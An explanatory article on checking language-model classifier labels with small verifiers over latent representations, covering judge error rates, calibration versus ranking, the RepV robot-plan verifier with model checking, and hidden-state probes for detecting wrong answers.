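# Checking and correcting language-model classifications with uncertainty in latent representations

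## Why language-model labels need checking, and what a latent representation is

Companies and researchers use language models as classifiers. The model receives a written rule and a case, such as a contract, a robot's plan or the log of a software agent's actions, and returns a label: compliant or non-compliant, safe or unsafe. Some of these labels are wrong. Latent verification is an attempt to catch them with a second, much smaller model, which uses a numerical representation of the case to estimate how likely the label is to be wrong. Depending on the estimate, the system keeps the label, changes it or passes the case to a person.

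Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, describe one such label. A software agent had retrieved public-health material from a website and republished it in a blog post. Human annotators labelled its conduct safe under both strict and lenient readings of the rules. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as judge, also returned "safe" all three times. The researchers then replaced phrases in the policy with synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), and the same model returned "unsafe" for the same conduct. Its rationale was that the agent lacked permission to reuse copyrighted text. That objection isn't absurd, but the label contradicts both the human annotators and the model's earlier label under an equivalent policy.

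Checking such a label means taking a case *x*, a rule *r* and the label *ŷ* from the *labelling model*, and estimating the probability that *ŷ* differs from the *reference label* *y*. The reference label is the one treated as correct, and it comes from a person, an answer key or a formal checker. The procedure that makes the estimate is the *verifier*. When there are only two possible labels, knowing that one is wrong also identifies the right one, so some verifiers not only flag a label as wrong but also *flip* it to its opposite.

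### How often the labels go wrong

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a large error rate in a language-model judge's labels in *PROBE*, a study of whether a simulated flight-booking assistant follows its operating policies. The judge scored compliance with four of these policies: obtain explicit confirmation before changing a booking, keep internal pricing codes private, mention premium options, and suggest a return flight where one is plausible. Two people independently labelled 208 instances and disagreed on one. On the other 207, the judge found 159 violations (77%) and the people found 42 (20%). The judge flagged 121 instances that the people considered compliant and missed 4 of the violations they found, so it agreed with them on only 39.6% of instances. None of its flags for the confirmation policy, which the researchers rated critical, were correct.

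Asking the judge again would not have exposed the problem, because repeated calls on 50 other conversations agreed on more than 90% of labels. The audit covers one judge, four policies and one simulated airline, and both annotators are authors of the paper. The conversations came from evaluation runs rather than ordinary customer traffic. The judge got 125 of 207 labels wrong (about 60%), which is evidence that a judge can fail this badly, but the audit is too narrow to estimate how badly judges usually fail.

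Weng and colleagues measured whether a label stays the same when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. They took records of agent behaviour from two public benchmarks and asked each judge to apply a six-part safety policy. They then rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. A rewrite entered the analysis only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and risk threshold.

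Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. To calculate the excess flip rate, the researchers therefore ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the disagreement between those runs from the disagreement after rewording.

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Highest excess for one kind of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
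| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% (exceptions moved) |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% (exceptions moved) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% (exceptions moved) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% (sentence structure) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 0.0% (sentence structure) |

The pooled excess is statistically distinguishable from zero for Claude-Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. It isn't for GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model than the other four, shows no excess at all. The judges do respond to the content of the policy: when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of labels changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. But among the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% of all flips fell on clear cases under rewrites that should have made no difference. (That share counts raw flips, so it includes some that a plain rerun would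 have produced anyway.)

A flip of this kind reveals an error without any reference label, because two opposite labels for the same conduct under equivalent policies cannot both be right. But an absence of flips does not show that the labels are correct. A judge that calls everything a violation never flips, and the flight-booking judge came close to doing that. Users also cannot rely on picking the steadiest model. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the highest, 6.1%, under a second one. Its reliability depended on the policy, which is a reason to check labels case by case.

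### Hidden states, embeddings and distance

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer of the model then updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "sharing" comes to depend on whether "must not" appeared earlier in the sentence. The vector at a given layer and token is called a *hidden state*, and in current models it usually has thousands of components. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the next token is the label, "safe" or "unsafe", the user sees only those probabilities, not the hidden state used to compute them.

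A *text embedding* is also a vector, but a separate model, the encoder, produces it by turning the finished text into a single vector, often by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Developers typically train the encoder so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The embedding of a plan is the same whichever model labelled the plan, so it contains no information about how that model arrived at its answer. Hidden states do contain such information, but reading them requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give for models they offer only through a paid interface. *Latent representation* covers both kinds of vector, as well as any *projection* of them, meaning a shorter vector that a further learned function computes from the original.

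Once each case is a point in space, a verifier can use distance. For example, six past cases with known reference labels might be points in two dimensions. The labelling model was right on three of them, at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and wrong on the other three, at (5, 6), (6, 5) and (7, 7). The first three form an *agreement cluster*, because the model's label matches the reference label, and the other three form a *disagreement cluster*. The *centroid* of a cluster is the mean of its points, here (2, 2) and (6, 6). The points equally far from both centroids form the line *x* + *y* = 8, which separates the two clusters without error.

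A new case arrives at (3, 4). It is about 2.2 from the agreement centroid and 3.6 from the disagreement centroid, so the verifier estimates that its label is probably right. A *probe*, a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states, usually works similarly, but it learns the boundary's position and tilt from the labelled cases instead of placing it midway between the centroids. Real clusters overlap, and with thousands of dimensions and few cases, it is easy to find a boundary that separates the past cases perfectly but predicts new ones poorly.

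### Ranking errors and stating probabilities

A verifier can be good or bad at ranking and, separately, at calibration. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated verifier gives many labels a 30% chance of error, about 30% of them turn out wrong.

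Ten invented cases show how much the two can differ. The labelling model is wrong on three of them, and three verifiers assign the ten cases the following probabilities of error.

| Cases | Label | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | wrong | 95% | 30% | 60% |
| 4–5 | right | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 6–10 | right | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Verifier A ranks the cases perfectly, but its scores are useless as probabilities. It gives cases 6 to 10 an 80% chance of error, and none of them is wrong. A rule that sends every case above 50% to a person would send all ten. Verifier B gives every case a 30% chance of error, which matches the three wrong labels in ten but doesn't help find them. Verifier C is also calibrated (three of the five labels at 60% are wrong, and none of the five at 0%), and it halves the number of cases a person has to read.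 B's failure is more serious than A's. With more labelled cases, someone can convert A's scores into sensible probabilities and keep the order, but no conversion can make B's scores separate right labels from wrong ones, because they are all the same.

Both failures occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports language models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but matched the observed frequencies poorly. A system can also have a good calibration score but separate right from wrong answers poorly. The common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system can push this error towards zero by always predicting the overall accuracy, as Verifier B does. In *Measurement Validity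 and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), two confidence signals had similar calibration errors, 0.036 for confidence that the model stated in words and 0.043 for agreement among its repeated answers. However, the agreement signal had more than twice the resolution, a measure of how well a signal sorts cases into groups with different accuracy.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a sense of what counts as a good AUROC. It finds that confidence signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating correct from incorrect answers to factual questions. The score depends heavily on the method. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained scoring component reached 0.88, while the language model's score for its own answers reached 0.57, not far above the 0.50 expected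 from guessing.

These numbers need to be compared with a baseline, which the flight-booking audit provides. In that audit, 121 of the judge's 125 wrong labels were "violation", as were 38 of its 82 right labels. A verifier that ignored the conversation and gave every "violation" label a higher error score than every "no violation" label would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.75. A latent verifier that scored 0.75 on those cases might have detected only which label the judge had given.

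### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A high error score can come from two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric*, or data, uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself. If a policy requires "explicit confirmation" and the customer wrote "sounds good", competent reviewers may disagree about whether that is enough, and a better model would not settle it. *Epistemic*, or model, uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is given text in a language it has rarely seen.

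Ambiguous cases need a clearer rule or a human decision, while unfamiliar ones need more labelled examples or outside information. Ambiguity also makes evaluation less reliable, because a verifier can be marked wrong for contradicting a reference label that another annotator would have reversed. Weng and colleagues handled this by calling a case clear when its strict and lenient human labels agreed and ambiguous when they did not. For three of the four smaller judges, excess flips under equivalent rewrites were about as common on clear cases as on ambiguous ones (3.7% against 3.3% for DeepSeek, for instance), so an unstable label does not by itself show that a case is ambiguous.

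In the two-dimensional example, a case at (4, 4) lies on the boundary, equally far from both centroids. It may be ambiguous, or the representation may lack the feature that would decide it. A case at (−10, −8) lies 15.6 from the agreement centroid and 21.3 from the disagreement centroid, so a verifier that compares the two distances would rate its label as more reliable than that of the case at (3, 4), even though no past case is near it. A verifier therefore needs to measure both which side of the boundary a case is on and how far the case lies from all the data used to fit the verifier. Some existing methods make this distinction. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) links distances among late-layer vectors to model uncertainty, and the spread of the output probabilities to data uncertainty.

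Language models are poor at making the distinction. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and let them answer, declare the question underspecified, or declare it beyond their ability. On questions that demand factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72.0 out of 100 for recognising underspecified questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. F1 combines how many such cases a model finds with how often its declarations are correct. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the distinction too crude for language models, though useful as a foundation. An unclear rule applied to an unfamiliar kind of document, for instance, would fall into both categories.

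### Three views of where reliability comes from

Researchers differ on what makes a verifier's estimate trustworthy. Some argue that training can produce a latent space in which right and wrong labels form separate groups, an approach *RepV* (2025) develops for robot plans. Others argue that the labelling model's own hidden states already contain signs of its errors that a probe can detect. A third group trusts neither kind of vector in itself and judges the verifier by its performance on labelled cases not used to build it.

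## The view that a learned space can separate right labels from wrong ones

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues published *RepV*, a verifier for robot plans, in October 2025. It addresses a trade-off between two ways of checking a plan against a rule. A formal method can prove that the plan obeys the rule, but someone must first translate the rule into a logical formula. A language model accepts the rule in ordinary English, but it sometimes returns the wrong label, and its users can't see why. RepV uses the formal method to label a few hundred example plans and trains a small neural network on them. The network learns what the paper calls a "safety-separable" latent space, where a flat boundary divides safe plans from unsafe ones. After training, RepV can check plans against rules that nobody has translated into formulas.

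In the driving experiments, it works as follows:

1. A planner, GPT-4.1-mini, receives a task such as turning left at an intersection and a list of functions that control the robot. It writes a short Python program.
2. The labelling model, OpenAI's o1-mini, reads the program and an English rule. It returns a label and a short rationale.
3. A separate encoder turns the program and the rationale into a text embedding with 1,536 components.
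4. The *projector*, a network with three layers and 197,000 parameters, compresses the embedding to 10 components.
5. The verifier checks which of two clusters the resulting point belongs to, and keeps or flips the label accordingly.

The formal method is needed only for training, calibration and testing, where it supplies the reference labels.

### How a model checker labels a plan

A *model checker* is a program that takes a formula and a description of everything a system could do, and determines whether every possible run of the system satisfies the formula. RepV uses one called NuSMV. Since the plans are Python code, the researchers first convert each one into a *finite-state automaton*, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the condition for moving from one state to the next. Their conversion algorithm parses the code into a syntax tree, applies a template to each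 construct it recognises, such as an "if" or a "while", and joins the pieces. Calls to the robot's functions become true-or-false statements. For example, `pedestrian_observed()` becomes "pedestrian", and `velocity_publisher()`, which sets the robot moving, becomes "publish velocity".

The checker also needs a description of the surroundings, because pedestrians come and go regardless of the plan. The researchers pair each state of the plan with a state of the world and allow a step only where both can take it. The checker then searches the combined diagram.

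The rule "Let pedestrians pass first" corresponds to this formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G (pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". Together, they mean that whenever a pedestrian is in view, the next step must not be a command to move. Two invented plans show how the checker applies this rule.

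```python
# Plan A
for _ in range(50):
    if pedestrian_observed():
        stop()
    else:
        velocity_publisher(1, 0)

# Plan B
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
for _ in range(50):
    velocity_publisher(1, 0)
```

Plan A satisfies the formula because it checks for pedestrians on every pass through the loop and stops if it finds one. Plan B checks once and then drives for 50 steps. If a pedestrian appears at the third step, the fourth is still a command to move, so the plan violates the formula. A language model could plausibly miss this because plan B also mentions pedestrians and contains a stop.

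The researchers print the formula without brackets, as G pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity. Under the usual convention, G then applies only to "pedestrian", so the formula means that if a pedestrian is in view at every step of the run, the robot must not move at the second step. Plan B satisfies this version. If the pedestrian is always there, the plan's first action is to stop, and if the pedestrian is ever absent, the formula is true automatically. The researchers presumably intended the bracketed version, which fits the English rule. But if NuSMV received the formula exactly as printed, some of the reference labels are wrong.

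Even a correctly bracketed formula can differ from the English rule it stands for. For each of the five formulas in the driving experiments, the researchers wrote six English versions, three for training and three for testing.

| What the formula requires | A training rule | A test rule |
|---|---|---|
| No movement command right after seeing a pedestrian | "Let pedestrians pass first" | "Slow down and let pedestrians cross safely" |
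| Movement once there is no pedestrian, car or red light | "Keep moving when it is safe to do so" | "Do not hesitate when the road is open" |
| No movement command right after seeing a car at a stop sign | "Yield to oncoming cars at the stop sign" | "Let oncoming cars pass before proceeding from the stop sign" |
| A stop at some point after seeing a stop sign | "Always stop at the stop sign" | "Remember to halt when you reach the stop sign" |
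| No driving forward or turning left right after seeing a red light | "Wait for the green light before moving" | "Red means stop; never ignore it" |

A plan that slows to walking pace for a pedestrian follows the rule "Slow down and let pedestrians cross safely", but it violates the first formula because it still sends a movement command. A right turn on red satisfies the fifth formula but breaks the rule "Wait for the green light before moving". The fourth formula allows the robot to drive past the stop sign and halt later. If o1-mini applies the English rule correctly in these cases, its label differs from the reference label and counts as an error. A verifier trained on enough of these cases would learn to flip correct labels.

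Model checking still has advantages as a source of labels. It applies the same standard to every plan, needs no annotators, and takes less than 0.1 seconds per plan, while o1-mini takes up to 3 seconds to produce a label and rationale. Writing the formulas takes the most effort, and RepV is meant to save that effort when a new rule is added.

### Training the projector and flipping labels

For each of 400 plans, the researchers drew one of the 15 training rules at random, asked o1-mini for a label and rationale, and ran the model checker on the matching formula. They then trained the projector with cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. They left the encoder unchanged. Training consisted of 10 passes through the data in batches of 20, or 200 updates, and took 144 milliseconds. The researchers used a second set of 400 cases, drawn the same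 way, to calibrate the probability that RepV attaches to each verdict.

The terms "safe" and "unsafe" are confusing here. The abstract describes a space that separates safe plans from unsafe ones, and the researchers write that the projector learns to predict rule compliance. But their decision rule works only if the clusters separate right labels from wrong ones, as this table shows.

| o1-mini's label | Cluster | RepV's verdict |
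|---|---|---|
| complies | "safe" | complies (label kept) |
| complies | "unsafe" | violates (label flipped) |
| violates | "safe" | violates (label kept) |
| violates | "unsafe" | complies (label flipped) |

"Safe" must mean that o1-mini agrees with the model checker, and "unsafe" that it disagrees. In the last row, o1-mini considers the plan a violation, but the plan lies among cases that o1-mini got wrong, so RepV corrects the label to compliant. If the "unsafe" cluster instead contained the plans that break the rule, RepV would be declaring a plan compliant when o1-mini considers it a violation and it lies among other violations, which makes no sense.

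The rule always gives one of two answers, with no option to leave the decision to a person. The researchers describe the boundary in two ways, as a linear boundary frozen after training and as a comparison of distances to the two centroids. Both divide the space with a flat surface, but the two surfaces can differ, so a case near the middle could get a different verdict from each.

One example in the paper tests a plan for crossing an intersection against the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians", a wording absent from the projector's training data. O1-mini labelled the plan a violation. Its rationale was that the plan "partially meets the rule", because it stops when it detects a pedestrian during the turn and completes the turn if the way is clear. The plan's point lay slightly closer to the disagreement centroid, so RepV flipped the label to "complies" and assigned the new label a probability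 of 97.1%. The model checker confirmed that the plan satisfies the pedestrian formula.

The rationale in this example almost contradicts its label. Stopping for a detected pedestrian is what the rule requires, and only the word "partially" hints at a violation. A person who read the label and the rationale together would probably have questioned the label too. The approach looks most promising for errors like this, because the evidence is in the text that the encoder receives. An error with a confident and coherent rationale would be harder to find this way.

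### Accuracy on four robots

The researchers tested RepV on plans for four platforms: the Carla driving simulator, a wheeled robot called Jackal, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and a PX4 quadcopter drone. They generated 40 plans for each platform and checked every plan against 5 English rules, giving 200 plan–rule pairs per platform. RepV's verdict matched the model checker's on at least 95% of pairs for Carla and Jackal and at least 90% for the Go2 and the drone. RepV beat both baselines on every platform, and the baselines lost much more accuracy on the Go2 and the drone than RepV did. The researchers reported a gain of up to 15% over the baselines.

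An accuracy of 95% means about 10 errors in 200 pairs, and 90% means about 20. If the pairs were independent, the margin of sampling error would be about 3 percentage points for the first figure and 4 for the second. Each plan appears in five pairs, so the true margins are probably wider.

Jackal is a weaker additional test than the Go2 or the drone because it shares its functions and tasks with Carla, while the other two have their own functions and formulas. RepV's input is the code of a plan, not the robot's sensor data, so moving from the Carla simulator to the physical Jackal robot changes almost nothing in that input.

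The driving test is also limited because, as the table of rules shows, each of its 15 new sentences paraphrases one of the five formulas from training. A simpler system could work out which formula a new sentence expresses and run the model checker on it. Picking one of five meanings for "Do not cross the intersection on a red light" isn't difficult, and the checker would return an exact verdict in less than 0.1 seconds. RepV's driving results show that it tolerates rewording, but not that it can check a rule with a new meaning. Tolerating rewording is still useful, given how easily the judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed their labels when a policy was reworded.

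### What the baselines can establish

The first baseline is GPT-4.1-nano, which classifies each plan directly. The researchers describe this baseline as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But the prompt in the appendix asks for a single letter, Y or N, which leaves a model like GPT-4.1-nano no room for written steps. So the paper compares RepV, which corrects labels from o1-mini and uses a written rationale, with a different model that apparently had to answer immediately.

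The second baseline is a ten-layer neural network that the researchers trained on 400 cases to predict compliance from an embedding of the plan. RepV's projector has three layers and also receives the rationale. A ten-layer network is harder to train on so little data. RepV's advantage over this baseline could therefore come from the rationale, the shallower network or the decision to predict o1-mini's errors instead of compliance. The researchers mention only plan embeddings as the baseline's input. If they left out the text of the rule, the network had to give the same answer for all five rules applied to a plan, so it could not have done well however well it was trained.

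The comparison lacks o1-mini's own accuracy before correction, which is essential because RepV's purpose is to correct o1-mini. If o1-mini was right on 80% of the driving pairs, RepV removed three quarters of the errors by reaching 95%. If o1-mini was right on 96%, RepV made the labels slightly worse. The published results fit both possibilities, because a weaker model's accuracy is little evidence of o1-mini's. The "up to 15%" is a gain over the two baselines, not a measure of the effect of flipping labels.

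Readers could use the same figure to estimate how much data the disagreement cluster is based on. If o1-mini was right on 90% of the 400 training cases, only about 40 were disagreements, or roughly 8 for each formula. That is few for a network with 197,000 parameters, which is already almost 500 for every training case.

These problems would be easy to fix. RepV already collects o1-mini's label for every test pair, so computing o1-mini's uncorrected accuracy requires no new model calls. Training a three-layer network on the same embeddings to predict compliance directly would take well under a second and would show whether predicting the labelling model's errors is better than building a second classifier.

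### Why the two groups might separate

The paper's pictures of the latent space show right and wrong labels mixed together before training and in two groups with a clear gap afterwards. A gap between training cases is weak evidence, because with 1,536 dimensions and only 400 cases, a boundary can usually separate even randomly assigned labels. The argument for RepV therefore depends on the results for new cases, which are the accuracy figures and a third picture in which plans for the Go2 and the drone fall into approximately the same two groups.

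The researchers attribute that third picture to how o1-mini, the labelling model, reasons. They say the latent space mainly captures this reasoning behaviour and contains little about driving or flying. O1-mini writes similarly about any robot, so the signs of a wrong label are the same across platforms. The pedestrian example fits this account, since a hedge like "partially" could accompany a wrong label in any domain.

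At least two other explanations fit the driving results. One is that the projector learns to judge the plans themselves. The embedding covers both the plan and the rationale, so the network could estimate from the code whether the plan complies, infer from the rationale which label o1-mini gave, and check whether the two match. RepV would then be a second opinion on the plan, and how o1-mini reasoned would hardly matter.

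The projector might instead learn which rules o1-mini tends to get wrong. Suppose o1-mini misjudged every case under the rule about not staying stopped on a clear road and was right on all the others. With equal numbers of cases for each of the five rules, its accuracy would be 80%. A verifier could identify that one rule from the rationale, flip every label under it and reach 100%. The clusters would be perfectly separate, but the verifier would not be assessing individual plans, and if o1-mini got some of those cases right, it would flip those correct labels too.

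The results on the Go2 and the drone count somewhat against this last explanation, because habits tied to traffic rules should not help with altitude limits. They don't distinguish between the other two explanations. Training one version of the projector on rationales alone and another on plans alone could do so, but the published experiments do not include this comparison. If the researchers are right, the version trained only on rationales should keep most of its accuracy, especially on new platforms.

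Under any of these explanations, the verifier depends on what o1-mini wrote. If o1-mini's internal computation nearly led to the opposite label but its rationale doesn't show this, RepV cannot detect it. Relying on text also lets RepV work with closed models such as o1-mini.

### Fine-tuning the planner on verified plans

The researchers also used RepV to improve the planner. They generated plans, kept those to which RepV gave at least a 0.8 probability of compliance, and fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1-mini on them. In a second version, the planner wrote two plans for each task, and the researchers used RepV's probability to choose the preferred one. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. The ranking has to use the probability that a plan complies, because ranking only by RepV's confidence in its verdict would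 make a plan that certainly breaks the rule rank above one that probably follows it.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the planner on all the plans, and separately on only the plans whose labels the labelling model had given a probability of at least 0.8.

| Training examples | Number | Steps until results settled | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 400 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Labelling model at least 80% confident | 150 | 270 | 74 minutes |
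| RepV probability at least 0.8 | 150 | 175 | 8 minutes |
| Pairs ranked by RepV (DPO) | 200 | 120 | 51 minutes |

The researchers tested the planners on 160 samples across the four platforms and used the model checker to measure the compliance rate, the share of plans that obey the rule. Both planners trained with RepV had rates 10% to 20% higher than the others, with a larger gap for the Go2 and the drone. If the samples were split evenly, each platform had 40, so a difference of 10 percentage points would be four plans. They repeated the experiment three times, which makes a chance result less likely, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

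The comparison with the labelling model's own confidence is the most useful of these, because both filters kept 150 examples. It suggests that RepV picks better training plans than the labelling model's stated probability does. The comparison with all 400 plans is less informative, because the unfiltered set presumably included plans that break the rules, and any reasonable filter would have removed some of them. The researchers also say that their method halves the amount of training data, but the confidence filter reduced it by the same amount. The training times are hard to interpret. The two filtered runs processed nearly the same amount of text in the same number of steps, yet one took almost nine times as long, more likely because of the load on the provider's servers than because of the choice of examples.

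The threshold of 0.8 may also make the result look better than it should. The researchers tried several thresholds, found that 0.8 performed best in testing, and used it in the main comparison. Unless they had fixed it beforehand, they chose it using the test results. A further baseline could have used the model checker to filter the training plans directly wherever a formula exists. This would have avoided RepV's errors and shown how much room for improvement RepV leaves.

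A higher compliance rate doesn't necessarily mean a better planner, because a plan can obey a rule by doing nothing. One of the five driving formulas prevents this by requiring the robot to move when the road is clear. The two drone formulas limit only altitude and landing speed, so a drone that never takes off satisfies both.

The drone plan in the paper's appendix comes close to this case. The drone's task is to fly a square, and the researchers report that RepV gave the plan probabilities above 95% on all the rules. According to the documentation of the drone's functions, the altitude check returns true when the drone is within its limit, but the plan abandons the flight when the check returns true. If the documentation is correct, the drone would stop at the first check, just after setting off. The printed plan for the Go2 calls a Python function that does not exist, `math.abs`, so the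 program would crash after the first nine metres. The researchers report that both robots completed their tasks, and the project page for *RepV* includes both tasks among its examples, so the code that ran must have differed from the printed code or documentation. Neither fault would necessarily change the label, because the conversion to an automaton follows the structure of the code and the robot's commands, and a program that crashes can still have a compliant structure.

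### The standing of the evidence

RepV grew out of several years of work on formal checks for generated plans. Earlier papers by its first author, Yunhao Yang, include a 2024 paper on verifying and refining language models for planning under safety constraints, and a 2025 paper with Bhatt and other colleagues on uncertainty in planning, which they presented at MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems. RepV is not on the MLSys list of papers for 2026, though it may be under review elsewhere. No other group appears to have published a replication, so the results rest on a single preprint, and o1-mini is the only labelling model named in its experiments.

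## The view that the model's own hidden states show when it is wrong

Because RepV cannot detect an error that does not show in o1-mini's rationale, other researchers look for signs of error in the labelling model's hidden states. They reason that a hidden state contains more information than the label. The model can give two cases the same 95% probability of "safe" even though their hidden states differ greatly, and some of that difference may depend on whether the label is right. If it does, a probe can learn the pattern from past cases.

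Researchers were fitting probes to neural networks in the 2010s to find out what each layer represents, before anyone used the idea to check labels. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, credit several papers from 2023 and 2024 with extending the method to truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Collin Burns and colleagues found a direction for truth without using labeled data. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements works at least as well as a trained probe, and Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a small set of truth-related directions that several models share.

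### Turning a hidden state into a score

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how the common scores work. The labelling model was right at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) and wrong at (5, 6), (6, 5) and (7, 7). The agreement centroid is *a* = (2, 2) and the disagreement centroid is *d* = (6, 6). The new case has hidden state *h* = (3, 4).

The simplest score compares the distances ‖*h* − *a*‖ and ‖*h* − *d*‖, here 2.24 and 3.61. Cho and colleagues convert them into a confidence that the label is right:

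confidence = e^(−‖*h* − *a*‖) / (e^(−‖*h* − *a*‖) + e^(−‖*h* − *d*‖))

This gives 80% for the new case. The figure depends on the units, even though it looks like a probability. Doubling every coordinate would raise it to 94% without changing the arrangement of the points.

*Mahalanobis distance* corrects for units by scaling distance by the group's spread:

D(*h*, *a*) = √((*h* − *a*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *a*))

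Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. In both clusters of the example, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ therefore has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 elsewhere. The new case differs from the agreement centroid by (1, 2), so

D² = (4/3)·1² − 2·(2/3)·1·2 + (4/3)·2² = 4

and the distance is 2. The same calculation for the disagreement centroid, with a difference of (−3, −2), gives D² = 28/3 and a distance of 3.06. The label still looks right.

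The points (3, 3) and (3, 1) are both 1.41 from the agreement centroid in ordinary distance, but scaling makes their Mahalanobis distances 1.15 and 2.00, because the cluster stretches from lower left to upper right and (3, 1) lies off that line. Mahalanobis distance also helps identify unfamiliar cases. All six past cases lie 1.15 from their own centroid, while the remote case at (−10, −8) lies 12.9 from the nearer one, so a limit on distance would flag it. However, the method needs a lot of data, because Σ contains about 8.4 million separate numbers for a hidden state with 4,096 components. Researchers therefore usually compress the vectors first.

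A *nearest-neighbour* score is the share of wrong labels among the *k* past cases closest to the new one, so it needs no centroids. With *k* = 3, the neighbours of (3, 4) are (3, 3), (1, 2) and (5, 6). One of these had a wrong label, so the estimated chance of error is one third. This method can handle clusters of any shape, but it needs past cases close to each new one.

Other scores use a *separating hyperplane*, the flat boundary *w*·*h* + *b* = 0, where *w* sets its tilt and *b* its position. The signed distance from *h* to this boundary is (*w*·*h* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖. Comparing distances to two centroids also gives a hyperplane. A point *h* is closer to *a* than to *d* when ‖*h* − *a*‖² < ‖*h* − *d*‖², and after ‖*h*‖² cancels, this becomes 2(*d* − *a*)·*h* < ‖*d*‖² − ‖*a*‖². In the example, that is 8*x* + 8*y* < 64, or *x* + *y* < 8. The new case is 0.71 from the line *x* + *y* = 8, on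 the side of the correct labels.

A *logistic probe* learns *w* and *b* from the labelled cases and converts the result into a probability:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

With *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −8, the new case has a 27% chance of error. Doubling *w* and *b* leaves the boundary and the ranking of cases unchanged but lowers the chance of error to 12%. Training has to find the right scale as well as the right boundary. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe's estimates from getting too close to 0% or 100% when the past cases separate perfectly.

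### Two centroids nearly match a trained probe

Cho and colleagues compared these scores on 11 open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. They mainly used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave a model a question and one of its answers, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and fitted a logistic probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They then tested the probe on questions not used to train it.

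The AUROC was 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, and all eight models with at least a billion parameters reached 0.91 or more. The last layer worked best in the GPT-2 models, while the best layer in the others was between the middle and about three quarters of the way up. The researchers chose each layer by its score on the same questions they used for the reported results, which slightly inflates the scores. Their check for this bias found almost none, but it covered only two models, and the number of dimensions is the only setting the appendix lists as varied.

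They also tested how much of the hidden state the probe needs. They used partial least squares to find the directions along which hidden states vary most closely with the correctness label, kept between 1 and 32 of them, and fitted a probe to each reduced version. For every model, the probe did best with 2 to 8 directions. The score for GPT-2 fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, while the score for Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 0.95 to 0.94.

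The researchers take this drop as evidence that the signal is low-dimensional. But it may partly reflect the number of labels, because each extra direction gives the method another chance to fit noise, and more labelled cases would reduce that problem. A few dimensions are enough to detect most incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, but another of the researchers' experiments suggests that they don't contain everything the model represents about correctness. After the researchers removed 32 predictive directions from the hidden states, one after another, the AUROC was still between 0.72 and 0.75 for the three larger models tested.

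In an eight-dimensional space, centroid distance scored within 0.02 of the trained probe on all nine models, and usually slightly above it. Mahalanobis distance did about as well. Nearest neighbours scored up to 0.03 below the probe, and distance to the nearest convex hull scored 0.02 to 0.05 below it, although the researchers state that all their geometric scores are within 0.02 of the probe.

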